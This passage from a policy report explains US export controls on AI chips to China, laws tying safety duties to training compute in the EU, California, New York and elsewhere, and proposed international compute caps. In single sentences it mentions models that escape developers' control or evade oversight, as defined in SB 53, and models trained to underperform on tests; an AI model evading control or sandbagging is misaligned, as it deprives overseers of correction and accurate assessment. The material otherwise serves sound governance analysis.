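Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X fit these limits closely. The H200 has a TPP of about 16,000, the same as the H100, and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The MI325X barely qualifies. It performs about 1,307 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,307 × 16, or roughly 20,900, and its bandwidth is 6,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000 and does not qualify.

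The rule also caps a product's exports to China and Macau at 50% of the amount the seller has shipped to American customers for use in the United States, measured by total processing performance. If Nvidia has sold a million H200s for American use, it can send at most 500,000 to China. Because the count starts at the chip's launch, a chip that sold well at home starts with a large allowance, but the allowance stops growing once American customers move on to newer chips.

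The seller must also certify that its exports won't delay any American order or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for American users. The conditions are a mild form of strategic denial, since BIS says they are meant to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding American capabilities or supply.

Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips are no faster than the seller says. The laboratory can test a sample from the batch. It must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial interest in any party to the sale.

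The checks on customers go further than the checks on chips. The seller must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and that no military or listed party will get remote access to them. It must find out how the Chinese buyer screens its own customers and protects its building. It must give BIS a list of the buyer's intended cloud customers from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. If the buyer rents out the chips, the seller must verify that the buyer will get BIS's permission before giving an undisclosed user the parameters of a model trained on them. Nvidia would probably have to take the buyer's word for much of this if the data centre were in Shanghai.

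President Trump announced the H200 policy on 8 December 2025 and said the United States would receive 25% of the sales. The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the charge became an import tariff. On 14 January 2026 he imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips, including the H200, with exemptions for chips that American data centres would use. H200s come from Taiwan and have to enter the United States for testing before they can go to China, so the seller pays the tariff when they arrive.

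The more generous policy applied only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still presumed denial for H200s shipped to China directly from Taiwan, or to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting H200s in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur. This seemingly perverse result has a rationale, since chips sent to Malaysia would not have counted towards the cap on exports to China, and chips sent straight from Taiwan would have avoided the American laboratory and the tariff.

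Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler argues in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled sales of the H200 will "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Someone who wants to keep China as far behind as possible could reply that the sales also strengthen Chinese AI developers. Both arguments concern which country leads, not whether anyone's models are dangerous.

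### The case for licensing buyers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can act fast. When companies complained that its October 2022 rule had given them no time to prepare, BIS answered that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for supercomputers and acquire key chipmaking equipment. This is a strong argument for imposing controls without notice on goods that can be stored, because a warning would encourage buyers to stock up before the ban.

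The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also lets BIS restrict exports without first publishing a proposal and waiting for comments. In November 2026, BIS used this existing authority to restrict remote access to chips, when a bill on the same subject had passed only the House of Representatives.

However, an administration can use the same powers to loosen controls just as quickly. The H200 rule took effect the day it was published, and BIS had not asked for comments on it either. The drawback of this speed is that China's access to chips may change with the state of trade talks.

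BIS also has less work because few companies supply AI chips. When the May 2026 guidance came out, an Nvidia official told Reuters that nothing had changed for the company because the Commerce Department had already explained the requirement in a letter to Nvidia. BIS expected the H200 rule to bring in only about 100 more licence applications a year.

The work is heavier for everyone else. One commenter on the 2022 rule said that it affected tens of millions of components, programs and other items, and that somebody had to analyse or mark each one. Another said that only a few specialists could understand the rule, and that smaller firms would either break it unknowingly or give up legal sales to be safe. BIS did not accept that the rule was so hard to understand, but it simplified the definitions of the listed chips.

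### Disguised buyers

All of these checks depend on knowing who the buyer is, and buyers can hide that. A Chinese company can set up a firm in another country, put a local owner's name on the documents, and order chips through it. If someone later uncovers the real owner, strict liability lets the government punish the seller, but by then the chips are in use.

Another problem with the Entity List is that officials must identify a company before they can list it, and may then have reasons to wait. In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticised the department for restricting sales to Megaspeed too late, and that Trump suggested the delay may have been meant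 to protect relations with China.

A disguised buyer can also design its own chips and hire a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others, to make them. In January 2025 BIS responded to this risk by requiring foundries and chip-packaging firms to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted data-centre chip. They can overcome this presumption only through one of a few specified routes, so a customer's claim that its chip is for cars or phones is not enough on its own.

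But BIS also left this safeguard in doubt when it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, argued that the May 2026 guidance had not fixed the problem, Tolomia reports. He said foundries such as TSMC no longer had to take special care to check whether they were making advanced chips for Chinese shell companies. The November rule tightened the presumption again. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule gives foundries and packagers fewer ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

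The five-country requirement addresses disguised buyers more directly. A Chinese company gains little by posing as a Malaysian one in Malaysia, because Malaysian companies also need a licence and BIS can investigate the buyer before any chips are shipped. The requirement also means paperwork and delays for honest firms in the five countries. A dishonest buyer would now have to pose as an American company or set up in a sixth country. The Commerce Secretary can add that country to the list, but only after US officials notice that chips are going there.

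## How do export rules reach what a chip is used for?

An exporter can break American law by selling a chip even when neither the chip nor the buyer requires a licence, because end-use controls depend on what the exporter knows about the item's purpose. These controls can cover goods too slow for the control list. BIS has applied them to supercomputers in China since October 2022, to AI models trained for weapons or military intelligence since May 2025, and to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies since November 2026.

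### What an exporter has to know

Under American export law, an exporter has "knowledge" of a buyer's purpose if it is certain of that purpose or aware that it is highly probable. Officials can infer this awareness if the exporter ignored facts in front of it or deliberately avoided learning them. Without this rule, sellers would be safest asking no questions. A seller that asks sensible questions and gets convincing lies has not broken an end-use control, but it could still be liable under the headquarters test.

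The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists eleven red flags that should make a seller of AI chips suspicious. One is a customer with only a home address who orders more chips than a person could use. Another is a data centre that can't confirm it has the electricity, cooling and floor space to run the chips it ordered, which may mean they are going somewhere else. A third is a cloud company that can't affirm that none of its users are headquartered in China.

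Some of these flags are weak evidence. The first, for example, is that the customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, which is true of every AI company founded since then. A flag does not prohibit the sale, but a seller that proceeds without investigating it will find it hard to argue later that it didn't know.

BIS also advises sellers to check more closely any data centre that can run 10 megawatts or more of servers with advanced chips. That is enough for about 7,000 H100s, if each uses 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and the cooling. Sellers should get written assurances from the data centre, and BIS recommends confirming them through a site visit or independent auditors.

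End-use controls can catch slower goods because they don't depend only on the speed of each item. A control list has to set a limit, and a buyer can make up for slower chips by using more of them, as the cluster builders of the 1990s did. The end-use controls on weapons go furthest and, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, require a licence for any item the exporter knows may be used for weapons. In principle, that includes the network cables and cooling pumps in a data centre.

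### Supercomputers in China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the supercomputer clause, § 744.23 of the export regulations, in October 2022. The clause defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100,000 trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, or 200,000 trillion on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. That volume holds about 400 server racks. A seller needs a licence for chips and computers that it knows will go into such a machine in China, including many far below the TPP threshold of 4,800. In 2023 BIS extended the clause to Macau and the other D:5 countries.

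Nvidia's H20, for example, stays below the listed speeds. It performs about 44 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, so roughly 4,500 of them make a supercomputer (200,000 ÷ 44). At 32 chips to a rack, they would fill about 140 racks, well within the volume limit. A seller needed a licence for the chips if it knew its Chinese customer was building such a cluster, but not if the customer wanted only a few hundred.

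In April 2025, US officials replaced a control on how Nvidia's H20 chips were used with a control on the chips themselves and their destination. From then on, Nvidia needed a licence for every H20 it sent to China, whatever the customer planned to build. Nvidia told investors that the government had cited the risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. Officials probably changed the rule because they doubted that sellers could find out how their customers would arrange the chips.

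The volume limit separates a compact machine from chips spread over a large site, but chips are now so fast that it excludes little. To stay outside the definition, a buyer would have to limit each rack to about 11 H20s or split the cluster between buildings.

The choice of number lengths matters more, because AI developers mostly train with numbers shorter than 32 bits. A designer could make a chip slower on long numbers, probably without much harm to AI training, and a buyer could then link many more of those chips before the cluster counted as a supercomputer.

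The same section of the regulations also requires a licence to supply the less powerful listed AI chips anywhere in the world if the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains. The regulations call this an end-use control, but it depends entirely on who receives the chip.

### Models trained for weapons or spying

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) applied older controls on weapons and military intelligence to the training of AI models. It describes three situations in which somebody may need a licence:

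- A seller supplies advanced chips to a cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train models for a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.
- A cloud provider that already has the chips starts using them for such training, or hands them to somebody who will.
- An American person or company supports such training in any way, for example under a service contract.

In each case, the licence requirement also depends on knowledge that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A Chinese retailer that trained a shopping assistant on rented chips in Malaysia would not trigger the requirement.

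The policy statement sets no minimum amount of training. It defines training as feeding a model large quantities of data while an algorithm improves its performance, so it could cover a fairly small model for designing nerve agents without covering an enormous commercial one. A rule based on a model's purpose tracks the danger more closely than any count of chips could, provided that somebody knows what the purpose is.

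Often nobody knows what a general-purpose model will be used for. The same model can write advertisements and sort intercepted messages, and when training starts, its developer may not have decided who will use it. A cloud provider in Malaysia knows even less about how the model will be used.

BIS dealt with this by making it riskier for companies not to know how their customers use the chips. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* suggests that the statement puts cloud providers on notice about customers from D:5 countries, which may let BIS attribute knowledge to the providers in some cases. A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule Rescinded* adds that a company's failure to investigate may increase its penalty. BIS can also put a foreign company on the Entity List for training models that could support these uses, even if the company has broken no rule.

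In its accompanying guidance, BIS encourages sellers to be still more cautious. It suggests that sellers ask cloud providers to attest that they don't give companies from D:5 countries access to advanced chips for training AI models. The attestation isn't limited to weapons-related training, so a provider that gives a harmless Chinese company this access could not honestly sign it. Some providers may have turned such customers away, although the law did not require them to.

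### Rented computing power

Until November 2026, a cloud provider that knew of no weapons or military-intelligence use could generally rent computing power to a Chinese company without a licence. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to January 2009, when BIS issued an advisory opinion that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to the export regulations. BIS confirmed that view in 2014.

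The reasoning was that an exporter sends goods, software or technical information abroad, while a cloud customer receives only the results of a computation and the chips stay where they are. But for AI, the result may be a trained model, which could be worth far more to the customer than the chips. A company that could not import H100s into Shanghai could send its data to Malaysia, train a model there and download it.

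BIS closed part of this gap with the data-centre clause, § 744.24. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the purpose as preventing companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the controls on shipping chips. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.)

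BIS attached the licence requirement to the chips, and the clause still doesn't treat renting as an export. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Access through an intermediary counts too. BIS considers applications case by case.

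If a data centre takes on its first such customer after buying its chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security treats the new service as a transfer of the chips, because their use has changed, and the owner or operator must get a licence. The company that sold the chips may not know about the new service. This provision matters because chips last for years and a cloud provider's customers change.

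According to Morrison Foerster, the clause covers only advanced chips on the control list and related equipment, software and technology. Unlike the supercomputer clause, it doesn't cover slower goods. The clause still applies to an American chip built into a foreign-made server, even though other parts of the regulations can exempt a foreign product if its American content is small enough.

Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise they may face future export restrictions. BIS set no deadline in its guidance on the headquarters test earlier in the year, which let genuine data-centre operators keep using their chips "until further notice", according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered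 Entities* (2026). Providers may also have to argue over whether their earlier services were legal, since Morrison Foerster considers several of BIS's statements on this contestable.

The clause probably does not cover data centres in the United States, because it applies to exports and to transfers abroad. Installing a chip in Virginia and renting it to a customer in Beijing is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority over such services by adding remote access to the activities BIS can control under the Export Control Reform Act. BIS could then regulate the rental itself, without having to find an export or a change of use. The House of Representatives has passed the bill, but the Senate has not.

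### What 12 million TPP amounts to

A volume of computing power is "significant" if its aggregate TPP, the TPP of all the chips added together, exceeds 12,000,000. An H100 has a TPP of just under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or about 330 of the newer B200s. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 760 H100s need about one megawatt, a tenth of the level at which sellers should examine a data centre more closely under the 2025 guidance.

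TPP is speed multiplied by the length of the numbers. At 16 bits, the limit therefore corresponds to 12,000,000 ÷ 16, or 750,000 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilisation, the chips perform 3 × 10^17 operations per second, so a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take

10^25 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 33 million seconds

That is slightly more than a year. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than ten years. Training with 8-bit numbers could halve these times, but a 10^26 FLOP model would still be out of date by the time a customer just under the limit finished training it.

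The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, meaning facilities that share resources, balance work and copy data over a network as a unified whole. An operator can't put 500 H100s for a Chinese customer in each of three connected buildings and treat them as three small services. The customer could try renting 500 from each of three unconnected companies. The customer would struggle to train one large model that way, because the chips in a training run must constantly exchange data, but could easily use them to serve finished models to different groups of users.

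The clause limits the computing capacity a provider can supply to certain customers without a licence, regardless of how long they use it or whether they train a model. Suppose one Chinese company rents 700 H100s for three years and another rents 10,000 for a month. At the same utilisation, the first can perform about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP and the second about 10^25. Only the second company's provider needs a licence, although the first company can train a model with more than twice as much compute. A provider that rents 1,000 H100s to a third company for a customer-service chatbot also exceeds the limit, even if that company never trains anything.

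BIS may have good reasons to limit capacity rather than total computation. It wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, and a limit this low keeps a customer from renting anywhere near enough chips from one provider to train a frontier model. A provider also knows how many chips it has rented out before the customer starts work, whereas a FLOP count reaches a threshold only after most of the computation is done.

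### What providers can find out about their customers

A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer has rented and for how long. It can multiply the number of chips by the rental time and the chips' peak speed to calculate the most compute the customer could have used. Electricity use and network traffic may suggest whether the chips are working together on one large job. None of this shows whether a model is for designing drugs or nerve agents, and customers can encrypt their data so the provider can't read it.

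Cloud providers also object to monitoring what their customers do. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. Cloud companies and their trade groups replied that the companies promise not to inspect customers' work, and that foreign customers worried about American surveillance would move to other providers. The objection is more than commercial, because a hospital or a bank has legitimate reasons to keep its data from the company that owns the computer.

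The privacy objection is strongest against rules that depend on what chips are used for, such as the 2025 guidance on weapons. It is weaker against the 2026 clause, because a provider can mostly comply by checking who owns the customer and how many chips it rents. Tracing the owners of a private company is also intrusive, but banks have long had to do it.

The exemption for commercial recommender systems again depends on knowing what the chips are used for. These systems choose which products or videos a website shows each user, and BIS does not consider them a comparable security threat. A Chinese video company may therefore rent thousands of H100s for recommendations without its provider needing a licence. If the company used some of them at night to train a language model, the provider would have to notice the change from the outside, inspect the work or trust the customer.

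### Whether a named use makes a control activity-based

All three controls mention something people do with chips, so they look like activity-based controls. The table tests each control by starting from a case in which it applies, changing one fact at a time, and showing what happens under that control alone.

| Control | The supercomputer or the customer's headquarters is in the United States instead of China | The computing capacity is very small | The purpose is purely civilian |
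|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers (2022) | No licence | No licence | Licence still needed |
| Training for weapons or military intelligence (2025) | No licence | Licence may still be needed | No licence |
| Data centres (2026) | No licence | No licence | Licence still needed, except for commercial recommender systems |

One could fairly call these controls partly activity-based, because they do not restrict every Chinese user. The data-centre clause does not restrict a Chinese university that rents 50 H100s, for example. For that university, the size of its project matters as much as it would under a general limit on compute.

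But an American company that uses compute in the United States for its own purposes triggers none of the three clauses, however much it uses. The supercomputer clause would apply only if the company built a supercomputer in Macau or a D:5 country. The data-centre clause would not apply if a data centre in Malaysia rented 100,000 H100s to an American developer, however dangerous the training run. These actor-based controls apply only to some of the actors' activities.

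Some end-use controls apply in every country. American export law requires a licence for any item that the exporter knows will go into making chemical or biological weapons, whether the buyer is Chinese or Brazilian. This control is much closer to being activity-based, although it covers only exports and doesn't apply to an American who makes such weapons in the United States with American equipment.

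BIS could similarly remove the customer's nationality from the data-centre clause, so that a foreign data centre would need a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP to anyone. The clause would still limit the size of the computer rather than what the customer did with it. To control training runs, BIS would also have to count the operations used to train each model.

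## Which laws attach duties to the amount of training compute?

The European Union and California already attach duties to the number of operations a developer uses to train a model. New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. Depending on the law, a developer that crosses the threshold must notify officials, test the model, publish a safety plan or report serious incidents. None of these laws limits the size of a training run or requires a developer to get permission before starting one.

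### The American order of 2023

US President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, set the first threshold of this kind, covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers had to tell the federal government about planned or ongoing training runs of this size and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful behaviour out of a model.

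For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousandth of the general one. When Heim wrote about the order in April 2024, no publicly known model had reached the general threshold, but one appeared to have passed the biological one.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Some state laws and federal bills still use the order's 10^26 threshold, but few use its lower biological threshold.

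### The European threshold

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

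These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date the Commission could start enforcing them with fines. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the threshold was still 10^25 in October 2026.

A developer can argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that it considers just as capable. The Commission can also ask a developer to withdraw a model from the European market and fine it for refusing. But it can ask for a withdrawal only because of the model's risks or a breach of the rules, not because of size alone.

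The European threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American one. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is twice the European threshold but a fifth of the American one.

The European count is also broader. As *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains, estimates of training compute usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The AI Act also counts the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data. A developer that used 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 3 × 10^24 to generate the data would therefore be over the threshold.

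### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). The count includes any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that the developer adds later.

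Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. The developer must publish a short report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them before or when it releases the model. It must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert the appropriate authority within 24 hours.

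SB 53's heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

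Every three months by default, large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally. This matters because a company may use a powerful model in its own research for months before anyone outside sees it. Unlike the 2023 order, SB 53 does not require developers to announce training runs in advance.

The main weakness of SB 53 is that each company writes its own framework. The law lists the topics the framework must cover, including the capabilities the company would treat as dangerous, but sets no minimum standard for any of them. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation from a large developer that breaks its own framework. A company with a lax framework therefore faces less legal risk than one that promised a lot and fell short. Smaller frontier developers don't face these penalties.

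California may add stricter requirements. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). On 18 November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight".

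### New York, Illinois and South Korea

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, signed amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The final version has the same threshold of 10^26 operations and revenue test of $500 million as SB 53, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Large developers will have to publish safety protocols.

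The amendments cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But they gave New York's financial regulator broad powers to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The regulator could therefore make the duties more specific without a new law.

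Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with a similar law. It goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the safety framework and audit requirements begin a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, since developers of the most advanced models operate nationwide.

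South Korea's position is less clear. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) gives a threshold of 10^26, citing the government's notice of the planned implementing decree. According to ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, a model must also meet other criteria, including being state of the art, before the safety duties apply. But Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* reports that the final decree left out the drafted safety provisions. The threshold may therefore have less legal force in South Korea than in California.

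### Attempts at a federal override

The Trump administration wants one national standard to replace the state laws. In December 2025 the President ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Congress or the courts would have to override them.

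Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws by early December 2026, but members were discussing several proposals. A June draft called the Great American AI Act used the 10^26 threshold and added a minimum revenue even for ordinary frontier developers, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal proposal so far on frontier safety, but argued that as written it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws.

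The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced on 23 July, grew out of the same effort. It would stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers, but would leave alone state laws on how people use AI. In September the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new members take their seats in January 2027.

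The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The state laws contain no such power. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only on a new finding of danger. The compute threshold would determine which models the power covers, but exceeding it would not itself be grounds for suspension.

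In September, senators were negotiating a separate draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

### Why legislators chose compute

A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, and so has time to protect the model and prepare the tests. Belfield grants that attaching these duties to what a model can do would be more direct, but points out that developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, or even released it, by which time somebody may have stolen it.

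The calculation is simple. Training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or piece of a word. A developer that plans to train a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens, and uses every parameter for each token, can expect to need

6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 10^26 FLOP

It would know months in advance that the model will be close to the American threshold.

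Training compute is also a rough guide to a model's capability. More compute steadily reduces a model's average error in predicting text, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of arithmetic in the GPT-3 family of models, where small versions almost always failed and performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Legislators therefore can't tell how much compute will produce a model that can help design a weapon, but they can use compute to pick out the models most likely to have abilities that nobody has seen before, and have them tested.

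Heim adds that a compute threshold is hard to evade without making the model weaker. A developer could train a model to do badly on a particular test while keeping its other abilities intact, but cutting the training compute usually makes the model less capable. The exception is when a developer finds a more efficient method, and over time such methods lower the compute needed for a given ability.

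Finally, a high threshold spares small developers. The earlier example of 10,000 H100s running for 290 days takes about 70 million chip-hours. At $1.80 per chip-hour, the price Heim assumed in 2024 and called optimistic, that run costs about $125 million, excluding staff. A run at the European threshold costs about $12.5 million. A university laboratory will rarely spend either amount on one model, and a company that can spend that much can probably also afford some safety tests.

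### Capability or use as the trigger

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that this whole approach measures the wrong thing because officials have confused the compute behind a model with the danger it poses. Ukraine's army uses small models with only millions of parameters on hardware about 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200. Someone in China has built an image dataset for training a model to find the radars and missile parts on American and allied destroyers. Training either kind of system takes far less than 10^25 FLOP.

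Gupta and Reddie would regulate AI as a weapon when someone intentionally uses it to cause harm or when it has demonstrated the ability to cause harm, whatever its developer intended. Officials would identify systems with that ability through constantly updated tests. Gupta and Reddie also argue that a definition based on harm would be harder to bargain away than a numerical threshold, because a government that wanted to relax a rule would have to explain which danger had passed.

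The military examples count less against SB 53 and the AI Act than against export controls. Legislators wrote those two laws for general-purpose models that might help a novice make a pathogen or escape their developers' control, and a model that recognises warships does neither. An army's targeting software is a matter for the laws of war and arms control.

The criticism is much stronger for specialised biological models. SB 53 covers only models trained on broad data and designed for general output, so a model trained only on viral genomes would fall outside it at any size. The 2023 order addressed this by setting a lower threshold for biological models. California could do the same, but its law would then cover some academic laboratories that it does not cover now.

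A trigger based on capability also leaves open which models must be tested. Testing every model would put thousands of harmless ones through expensive tests, but if the law covers only models that have already shown a dangerous ability, officials will act too late for some of them. Existing laws solve this by using compute to select models and then tests to assess them. Gupta and Reddie's tests would fit well into the second step, but a dangerous model below the compute threshold would still go untested.

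Basing duties on how a model is used has a similar problem with timing. A law against using AI to attack a power grid can punish an attacker only after the attack or the attempt, and it doesn't help if the model acts on its own. Such a law is still sensible, and Heim wants rules on use alongside thresholds. But for catastrophic risk, most of the value comes from examining the model before anyone misuses it.

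### Duties that depend on the size of the company

Entity-based regulation places duties on developers whose spending or revenue is above a certain level. The argument for it is that much of what makes AI development safe or dangerous depends on the company rather than on any one model. For example, the framework SB 53 requires covers how a company protects unreleased models from theft and who inside the company checks that staff follow the rules. A purely entity-based law would apply to a big AI company even if each of its models was below the compute threshold.

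SB 53 is only partly entity-based, because a company's revenue starts to matter after the company crosses 10^26 operations of training compute. New York originally defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on compute, roughly the cost of one training run at that threshold. When the state switched to a revenue test, it exempted well-funded companies with few customers from the heavier duties, although their models may be as dangerous as an established company's.

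The FRONTIER Act would classify frontier developers by their revenue and their spending on AI development over the previous three years. A large developer would have revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion. A very large one would have revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion. Very large developers would have to give a licensed outside organisation continuing access to check whether they were keeping catastrophic risk acceptably low.

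The table compares a start-up with an established company. The start-up has $80 million in yearly revenue and has spent $1.5 billion on AI, while the established company has $20 billion in yearly revenue and has spent $30 billion on AI. The table assumes that neither has trained a larger model than the one shown.

| Developer | Training run (FLOP) | EU AI Act | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
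| Start-up | 2 × 10^25 | Systemic-risk duties | None | None |
| Established company | 2 × 10^25 | Systemic-risk duties | None | None |
| Start-up | 2 × 10^26 | Systemic-risk duties | Basic reports | Basic reports, safety framework, yearly audit |
| Established company | 2 × 10^26 | Systemic-risk duties | Basic reports, safety framework | Basic reports, safety framework, yearly audit, continuing outside checks |

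Like export controls, a revenue or spending test applies to some actors and not others, but it does not depend on the developer's country. Under SB 53, a Chinese company would have the same duties as an American company with the same revenue that released the same model in California. The law does favour the federal government. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

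## What would a limit on everyone's training compute require?

A compute cap would go further than existing laws on training compute by prohibiting training runs above a set number of FLOP. Most proposals add a lower threshold above which a developer needs a licence or an inspector's approval. The proposed caps differ by a factor of a thousand. Governments would also have to find hidden chips, whatever cap they chose.

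### Proposed caps and licences

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which set compute limits. The strictest limit is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The United States and China would lead the treaty, which would stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) and *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) set much higher limits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "pause button" that would halt large training runs by restricting access to chips.

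| Proposal | Prohibited above (FLOP) | Licensed or monitored above (FLOP) | Limits on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 for new models, 10^23 for further training of existing ones | 10^22 | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None set | None set |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | Prohibited above 10^19 FLOP per second, licensed above 10^17 |
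| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 | Prohibited above 10^20 FLOP per second, licensed above 10^18 |

Al Ramiah and colleagues mention the 10^25 cap only as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny, and they suggest that an expert panel revise the limit regularly.

A limit on computing speed can matter more than a limit on total training compute. Ten thousand H100s at peak speed perform about 10^19 FLOP per second, and at 40% utilisation they would need eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP. If the speed limit in *A Narrow Path* applies to training clusters, few developers would get near its cap on total compute.

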